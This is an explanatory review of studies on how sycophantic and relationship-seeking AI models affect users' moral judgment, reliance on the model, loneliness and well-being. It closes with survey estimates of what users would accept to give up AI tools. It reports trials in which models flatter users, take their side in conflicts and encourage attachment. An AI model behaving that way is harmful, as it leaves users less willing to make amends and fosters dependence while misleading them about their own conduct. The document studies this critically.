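*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model approved or disapproved of what each person had done.

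Afterward, people whose AI had agreed with them rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to repair the relationship. When asked whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, they answered about half a point (10%) lower on average. Yet they rated the AI's responses 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more, and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions.

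In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a single reply that was either approving or critical. Approval reduced willingness to make amends by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of messages contained an apology or admission of fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

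The imagined disputes came with an outside opinion about who was at fault, but in the live chats nobody heard the other side. Some of the people who became less willing to apologize may therefore have had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions within minutes of the chat and didn't check whether anyone later made peace.

The agreeable AI was compared with a critical one. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in willingness to apologize may therefore come from the critic making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. The final paper acknowledges that there was no neutral version, and explains that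 people often took neutral replies as approval.

### How much agreement people like

Two other trials included an ordinary assistant, and their results suggest that people like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was an ordinary assistant with no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. People were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and found it less respectful. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one, which already tended to agree with users.

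In a separate experiment, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had drafted. The final emails were about equally good with all four, possibly because the tasks were fairly easy and left little room for better feedback to help. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its opinions. People may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed, and a warmer critic might have done better.

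Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people thought a more sycophantic chatbot was less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Participants may also have been less willing to use it again. The study gave 1,510 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to one of the two chatbots or decided without any chat.

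This trial also included a comparison with no AI, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. The ordinary chatbot mostly raised points that favored what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who hadn't chatted, apparently because the chatbot also gave them useful information. The effect was weaker with the more sycophantic chatbot, but its users didn't end up further apart than people who hadn't chatted. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result for AI advice, 82% expected it to drive people apart.

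These results don't refute Cheng's, because dividing three dollars with a stranger is very different from fighting with a sister. But they make it unsafe to assume that advice from a somewhat sycophantic assistant is worse than no advice. They also weaken the prediction that optimizing for ratings will make assistants more and more flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides similar evidence from people choosing between pairs of answers. The answers they preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Ratings seem to give developers a strong reason to avoid making assistants bluntly critical, but a weaker reason to make them more flattering.

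### Three weeks of agreement

The longest of these trials compares a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including some of Cheng's team, reports five studies with 3,075 people. The sycophantic AI supported the user's views, while the neutral AI offered several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any remaining validating language from the neutral AI's responses.

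The first three studies tested what people want from advice and what they get. When 228 people rated the kinds of support they would value, they wanted much more understanding and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, but about as much practical advice from either. Another 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs. The sycophantic one gave them more emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and more validation (by 0.73 SD), which people had said they mainly look for in friends and family, but it gave no more practical help.

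In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice, then talked to an AI about their situation. Those who got the sycophantic AI expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (0.26 SD).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest were a control group with no assigned AI. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with users of the neutral AI, users of the sycophantic one found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

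However, their satisfaction with real-world social interactions was lower, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI. The table lists this and the other main comparisons.

| Outcome | Difference with sycophantic AI (SD) | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the AI relative to close people | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
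| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

The sycophantic AI also made no difference to people's general mood. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with it didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who asked different questions, but it adds to the suspicion that the critic produced some of the effect they found.

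The control group filled in only the first and last surveys, but the researchers tracked social satisfaction in the surveys they gave during the three weeks. The comparison therefore shows that social satisfaction was lower among people who used a sycophantic AI than among those who used a neutral one, but not whether it was lower than it would have been with no AI. The neutral AI might have raised satisfaction while the sycophantic one left it unchanged.

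### Picking a favorite after three exchanges

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. Allowing for chance, its true share is plausibly between 50% and 59%.

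People who picked the agreeable AI were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity. So the majority weren't necessarily misled about the quality of the advice, and many seem to have wanted a good listener and recognized that the agreeable AI was one.

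But participants chose after three exchanges with each AI, before any advice could have succeeded or failed, and nobody had told them about the findings on social satisfaction. Their vote is a good measure of which AI people like at first, but weak evidence of which one they would want after experiencing the results of its advice. Nearly half chose something else, which is a reason not to treat users' preferences as uniform.

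### Advice that people followed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial to see what people later did with AI advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). It recruited 2,302 UK adults for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

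By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. This figure is less striking beside the 59.5% of the hobby group who said the same, since the AI had offered them suggestions too. Among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% reported doing what the AI suggested. People may not follow just any advice, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes another experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

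Following the advice didn't leave people better off than chatting about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and other matters into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, the two groups' scores showed no detectable difference. The groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better.

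People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the hobby group showed the same pattern. The difference therefore doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better, or some participants may report good news about everything.

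A 20-minute chat is brief compared with everything else that happens in three weeks. A conversation about knee pain could also be worthwhile without changing a score that covers sleep, friendships and work. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show whether both kinds of chat were better than no chat. Even so, the results show that a high rate of following advice is poor evidence that the advice helped.

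Luettgau and colleagues randomly varied whether the AI had personal details about the user, but not how sycophantic it was. When the AI had those details, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, though no higher than the hobby group's. The researchers also had a model score the transcripts for sycophancy. Overall, the scores didn't predict whether people followed the advice, but in a later exploratory analysis, people followed it more often when the AI had flattered them.

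People who give advice at work can rate AI advice more favorably than these results might suggest. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) showed replies to posts about self-discipline to teachers, coaches, counselors and others in such jobs, without identifying the sources. These judges ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human replies on Reddit, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The ranking could be right even if neither the AI's advice nor the strangers' does much for well-being. The judges were also only predicting long-term benefit, and nobody checked whether the posters became more disciplined.

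### Is feeling understood a benefit?

The drop in social satisfaction is the most worrying result in these trials, but the evidence for it is thin. A difference of 0.20 SD means that the average user of the sycophantic AI was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group, and both groups were well above the middle of the scale. The researchers preregistered the measure, but as an exploratory one, and three of their four main outcomes showed no effect. A single exploratory result from a study with so many measures needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

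The drop in satisfaction has a plausible explanation, which makes it harder to dismiss. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic AI. This narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. People may have begun to compare their friends with a listener that never gets tired or changes the subject. However, the gap itself was not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused both the narrowing and the drop in satisfaction.

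People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt understood 12 times in three weeks, enjoyed it, and saw their friends as much as before. A defender of the AI can argue that, for someone with nobody to talk to, this could be worth far more than a fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale. But if the good feelings were a large benefit even on a hedonist's terms, they should have improved people's general mood, and they didn't. The month-long trials of AI companionship are a better place to look for such a benefit, because they involve conversation that people have for its own sake.

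A high rating for advice also doesn't show whether the person got what they came for. It could come from someone who wanted comfort after a fight and got it, or from someone who wanted to know whether to apologize and may have left feeling understood and less likely to do it.

### Would they choose it again if they knew?

The researchers in these trials never asked participants to reconsider their preference after learning about the effects. Cheng and colleagues came close by accident when, at the end of the live study, they told participants that the AI's stance had been assigned for the experiment and wasn't a real judgment of their behavior. But they had already collected the participants' ratings of the AI and didn't ask for new ones.

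The closest thing to a test is a trial of warning labels. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong, and that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Those who saw the warning trusted the AI a little less, rated its responses 0.14 SD lower, and were slightly less inclined to return. But they felt just as understood, and the warning didn't detectably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

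This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that informed users will correct for flattery by themselves. Approval can also fall while the influence stays the same, so a lower rating wouldn't show that a user had escaped the effect. But a banner is a general caution that people read while they are busy with their own problem. It doesn't require them to weigh anything, and these participants had no other AI to choose.

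A proper test could start where the three-week trial ended. The researchers would let participants try both kinds of AI, ask which they prefer, and then show them the trial's results, including how small the effects were and which outcomes didn't change. Participants would then choose again and get the AI they chose for another month, so that their choice had consequences. A comparison group would choose a second time without seeing the results, because some people change their answer when asked again. If 30% of the informed group switched and 20% of the comparison group did, only the extra ten points could be due to the information.

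If most people kept the sycophantic AI, that would be much better evidence that it benefits them than the 54.6% result after three exchanges, and critics would have to explain why informed adults shouldn't have it. Developers would have less excuse for treating the first choice as what users want if many people switched. However, participants might switch because they guess that the researchers disapprove of flattery (a demand effect), and an average effect wouldn't show how the AI affected any one person's friendships.

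The test would also leave out the other person in the quarrel. Someone with all the facts might decide that they like an assistant that takes their side, even though their sister is still waiting for an apology.

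## Month-long trials of emotional and companionable conversation

People also talk to AI systems for company. In a survey of 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population, a third said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. The survey was the first step of a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The trial examined whether people kept enjoying an AI that tried to befriend them, how attached they became, and whether they were better off.

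### Five levels of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies, each made up of a warm, personal reply and a formal, detached reply to the same message, and used them to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the model's internal numbers makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes detached ones more likely. The researchers added all or half of the vector, subtracted all or half of it, or left the model unchanged.

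The trials used steered models rather than written instructions to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a slightly wider range of vector strengths than the trial used. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

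Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned which version they got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people from the same pool of volunteers had one conversation and answered a survey roughly a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

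### Liking fades a little

The table compares the two friendly versions, which had the vector added, with the two distant versions, which had it subtracted. All scales run from 0 to 100. The last row shows scores from the end of the trial, and the other rows show averages over the month.

| What participants rated | Friendly versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher |
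| How likeable it was | 5.4 higher |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 higher (easily due to chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 higher |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 higher |

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A developer who compared the versions after a single chat would have overestimated the end-of-month difference almost threefold. The friendly versions lost about 3 points over the month, and the rest of the change came from people rating the distant ones higher. Ratings of helpfulness stayed about equal throughout.

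Meanwhile, people's sadness about parting from the AI rose by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking, which also occurs in some addictions.

The evidence that liking faded is stronger than the evidence that wanting grew. Sadness at parting from the AI grew more with the friendly versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when people were losing the AI for good rather than just until Monday, as in earlier weeks. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of the urge to seek out AI companionship. People's stated likelihood of seeking it is a closer measure. A single conversation with a friendly version had no clear effect on that likelihood a month later, but four weeks of conversations did.

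Even ratings didn't always improve with more friendliness. The version with half the vector added was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the friendliest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was as friendly as Llama with a little over a quarter of the vector added, not far from the half that produced the most attachment.

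### Saying goodbye

Kirk and colleagues compared what participants said with what they did. At the end of the study, participants were told that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money.

About 44% said goodbye. Their average sadness score was 66, compared with 36 among those who left without saying it, so the sadness ratings seem to have reflected how people felt. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which suggests that people weren't just being polite. But people didn't say goodbye to the friendly versions significantly more often than to the distant ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the most distant version. About 16% of those who did felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2%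 to 3.5% for the other versions.

The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

For most people, how much they liked the AI and how sad they were about parting from it moved together. The worrying group is the 23% who became sadder about parting from the AI but liked it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a distant one, one more person would join this group. If the friendly version also discussed personal matters while the distant one discussed policy, one more would join for every 11 people.

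These estimates count someone whose liking fell by one point the same as someone who came to dislike the AI, so they are less alarming than they sound. The researchers also tested only for an increase in this group. With the usual two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, the one-in-23 result would have been only borderline significant. The evidence for the one-in-11 result is much stronger.

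### No better off after a month

Before and after the trial, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health was the same with the friendly and distant versions, and any true difference was plausibly at most 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. These estimates were precise enough for the trial to have detected even a small average benefit from friendliness.

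The friendly versions lifted people's mood about 2.5 points more during each conversation, but this advantage also shrank over the month. At the end, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, so a company relying on an exit survey would have seen a favorable result.

Discussing personal matters did slightly less for emotional health than discussing policy (a difference of 0.06 SD), which is odd if people benefit from confiding in an AI. The personal conversations needn't have done harm, since people who had them ended up about as well as those who had talked to an AI once, while people who discussed policy ended up slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations took up time that could have gone to something more useful. This is only a reasonable guess, because it depends on comparing two groups that weren't randomly assigned.

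### Could the attachment be healthy?

Excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, so falling ratings and rising sadness don't by themselves show that anything is wrong. Kirk and colleagues reply that a healthy relationship brings people closer, whereas participants felt less connected and understood over the weeks, especially with the friendly versions. They also note that the conversations had no lasting benefit.

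This is a good reason to doubt that the AI was doing what a friend does, but it is weak evidence that the attachment was harmful. People are also sad when a holiday ends, and they don't expect it to change their score on a depression questionnaire a month later. The friendly versions didn't make people lonelier either. For the average participant, ten minutes a day with a friendly AI seems to have been mildly pleasant and mildly sad to give up. The attachment would be more concerning if it led people to spend more and more time with the AI, which the trial's fixed schedule prevented.

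### Relief that doesn't last

Other experiments have found that AI companions make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness before and after a single session, and found that chatting with an AI companion reduced it about as much as interacting with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit seemed to come mainly from feeling heard. People also underestimated how much the companion would help. A further study found that loneliness fell over the course of a week.

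People who rate their loneliness before and after chatting with an AI companion can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with a single rating at the end, and they found the benefit again.

The results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. Suppose someone's loneliness falls ten points during a chat each evening and returns to its earlier level before the next chat. Surveys before and after each chat would show a benefit every day for a month, while surveys at the start and end of the month would show none, and both would be accurate.

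A University of British Columbia trial supports this explanation. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterward. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the research, told 404 Media that people feel better right after talking to AI, but "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard."

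Brief relief still has some value, and a hedonist would count every hour of it. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the same trial, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks it is reasonable to eat chips if you are starving and have nothing else, as long as they don't replace better food. Trials that assign everyone the same few minutes a day can't easily show whether AI companions replace better company.

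### People who chat more

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants could chat as much as they liked beyond a daily minimum. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the revised version of the paper, none of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people, so the trial could have missed small effects.

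In every group, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because they chose how much to use it, the extra use may be a result of loneliness rather than a cause. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week will probably chat more and also finish the month lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't account for the breakup, because it happened later. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers could randomly assign people different daily limits, such as ten minutes or an hour.

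The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the beginning, but that might have happened without the chatbot.

### A year of chosen use

People who seek out an AI companion may differ from volunteers who are paid to talk to one. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews in which users often reported turning to companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Such users might benefit more than the average trial participant because they need the company more, or they might be more easily harmed.

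Two studies followed people who made this choice for themselves. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*. At any one time, between 26% and 30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

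This is better evidence than a single survey because it shows which change came first, but something else, such as slowly worsening depression, could still cause both. The study also measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their results give stronger support to the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots than to the idea that chatbots make people lonelier.

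Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. At the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is consistent with AI companions displacing friends, but because the researchers measured all three at the same time, they can't tell whether people chatted more because they were already seeing less of their friends. The estimated effect of engagement on well-being through time with others was also tiny, about 0.02 SD for each SD of engagement.

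AI can also encourage people to talk to each other. Dunn describes another experiment in which half the participants used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation with someone in their lives, and the other half talked to it about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to go through with the conversation.

### Is four weeks long enough?

Some chatbots have helped people within four weeks. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that its developers trained on simulated therapy sessions, with 210 adults who had significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Those with access improved more than those on a waiting list. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved students' well-being relative to that of students who didn't get it.

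These chatbots had a therapeutic purpose, and the trials compared their users with people who had no chatbot. Therabot's users also had symptoms, whereas many of Kirk's participants were probably fine to begin with and had less room to improve. A friendly AI might still help very lonely people. A month-long trial could detect such a benefit if it recruited only very lonely people and kept some of them on a waiting list for comparison.

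Four weeks was probably too short to show where liking and wanting end up. Participants still found the friendly versions more engaging on the last day, but the difference was shrinking and would have disappeared in the seventh week if it had continued to shrink at the same rate. If people still missed the friendly versions more after that, it would be a much clearer case of wanting without liking than the trial provides.

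## What people would accept to give up AI tools

Participants in the month-long trials rated how sad they were to lose their AI, but a sadness score is hard to compare with anything else. Economists prefer to ask about willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. Researchers have used WTA to estimate that AI chatbots are worth well over $100 billion a year to Americans.

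### Why ask what people would accept?

The price of a free chatbot doesn't show how much its users value it. One user might barely notice losing it, while another would pay $200 a month to keep it. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it consumer surplus, and usually treat it as the person's benefit.

Researchers could ask people how much they would pay for access to AI tools. But people tend to demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) surveys research on this gap, in which experiments typically start by giving someone an item such as a coffee mug. AI users already have access, so their willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment they would take to give it up, fits their situation better. WTA also accounts for subscriptions, because someone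 who gives up a paid chatbot saves the fee and can accept a smaller payment.

### One offer per person

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no.

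A single answer reveals little about the person who gave it. Someone who accepts $50 might also have accepted $5. But because the amounts were random, the share who refuse each one traces out a demand curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a logit, to the answers:

P(accepts $p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets how readily people accept small payments, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the amount. Half of users accept when α + β ln p is zero, which gives

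median WTA = e^(−α/β)

The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean WTA = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ [1 − P(accepts $p)] dp

This works because someone whose minimum is $80 refuses every lower offer. Adding up the share who refuse at each dollar therefore gives the average minimum. The sum stops at $500, the highest offer, so anyone who would hold out for more counts as accepting $500.

The median was about $11 and the mean was $124.50. Even at $500, 12% refused. The two formulas produce that median and mean only if α is about −1.0 and β about 0.41, which implies the following curve:

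| Payment for a month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The last figure is higher than the 12% who actually refused $500. The curve may therefore overstate how many people value AI very highly, so the mean may be somewhat too high.

### From $124.50 to $172 billion

To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 and an outside estimate that 56% of adults use generative AI, which gives about 115.3 million users. Then

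$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from user growth. For comparison, the 2026 paper cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025. If these figures are roughly right, users keep most of the value.

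However, the total depends heavily on the $500 limit. When β is below 1, the mean keeps growing as the limit rises, and would be infinite with no limit. On the fitted curve, a limit of $200 would give a mean of about $65 and a total of $89 billion, while a limit of $1,000 would give about $202 and $279 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly call their limit conservative, since some people would demand more than $500. But the survey is better evidence that the total is growing than that it is $172 billion.

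### The average user and the typical user

The mean is almost 11 times the median because a minority of users would demand hundreds of dollars to go without AI for a month, while half would do it for about the price of a lunch. On the fitted curve, amounts above $100 account for roughly 69% of the mean, although only 29% of users would refuse $100. The total can therefore be very large even though the typical user wouldn't miss AI much.

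WTA measures how much worse off people expect to be with the next best thing, so the typical user can have a low WTA and still find AI useful. Someone who uses a chatbot to find recipes, for example, can go back to a search engine. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high WTA. Regular users' median was about $37 higher than infrequent users', after adjusting for other differences. Using AI for work added about $9.

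The median has also risen, but it isn't clear by how much. The 2026 paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in a table and $2.27 in the text, so by March 2026 it had either more than tripled or risen fivefold. A smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of $0.52. But Avinash Collis, one of the researchers, has presented 2024 figures in which 50.6% of users preferred keeping AI to receiving $3, and 46.5% preferred keeping it to receiving $7, which suggests a median above $3. These earlier estimates are too inconsistent to show a longer trend.

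### Would people really take the money?

People in these surveys didn't have to give up AI or receive the payment, so their answers may be subject to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* covers 28 studies of what people would pay and starts from the common belief that people overstate this amount by a factor of two or three.

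Questions about what people would accept seem less prone to hypothetical bias. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) analyzed 21 studies that asked both hypothetical and real questions. Most of the evidence showed either no bias or less than researchers usually find for willingness to pay. The paper's own experiment with containers of honey found no significant difference between hypothetical and real answers. *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods* (Liu and Tian) found a bias in the other direction, with people asking for about 12% less when the question was hypothetical.

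These results are only moderately reassuring about AI. Most people know what going without a jar of honey would be like, but they may find a month without AI harder or easier than they expect. It is also easy for them to agree to give up ChatGPT for a hypothetical $20 when nobody will check whether they start using it again.

Enforced offers deal with part of the problem. In one common method, a person states the least they would accept, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least that high, the person gets the full offer and has to give up the product. Asking for more can't raise the payment, and someone who would accept $30 but asks for $50 will miss out on an offer of $40. *PRISM-X* (2026) used the same principle in reverse by having people bid for weekly subscriptions to AI assistants. Anyone who bid at least the researchers' cost would get access at that cost, so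 there was nothing to gain by bidding low. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that giving answers real consequences is one of several ways to reduce the bias.

### When people would pay to be rid of a product they use

Even an enforced offer measures only decision utility, the value implied by people's choices, and people can choose badly. For example, the programmers in METR's study might have demanded a lot of money to give up a tool that was slowing them down.

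People can also demand money to give up a product they wish didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They first measured how much money each student would accept to quit alone. Next they asked how much the student would accept if the researchers had also asked all the other participants at their university to quit for money. Finally, they had the student choose for all participants, including themselves. In this last step, students could either ask for money to shut the platform down or pay to have it shut down.

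| Who quits for four weeks | TikTok users, average value of keeping it | Instagram users, average value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, with the others asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone taking part | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay to have everyone quit, including themselves. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for this.

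To see how this can happen, let u(1, X) be the value to someone of using a free platform when a share X of other people use it, and let u(0, X) be the value of staying off it. Count a world in which nobody uses it as zero. Then

WTA to quit alone = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X)

On the TikTok averages, u(1, X) is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −$79. The average user is $24 worse off than if the platform didn't exist, but would be another $55 worse off if they were the only one to leave. An ordinary WTA survey would record that $55 as a benefit.

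The figures for quitting alone are more reliable than those for everyone quitting. The researchers promised a campus-wide shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at 45% on average. Many users also declined to take part, and those who took part may have liked the platforms less than those who declined.

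Answers to a simpler question support the result for Instagram better than the result for TikTok. According to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, but only 33% of TikTok users said the same of TikTok. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without map apps, and students put a clearly positive value on having them, so general hostility to phone apps doesn't explain the findings. Among people who used a platform but wished it didn't exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

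### Keeping up with other people's AI

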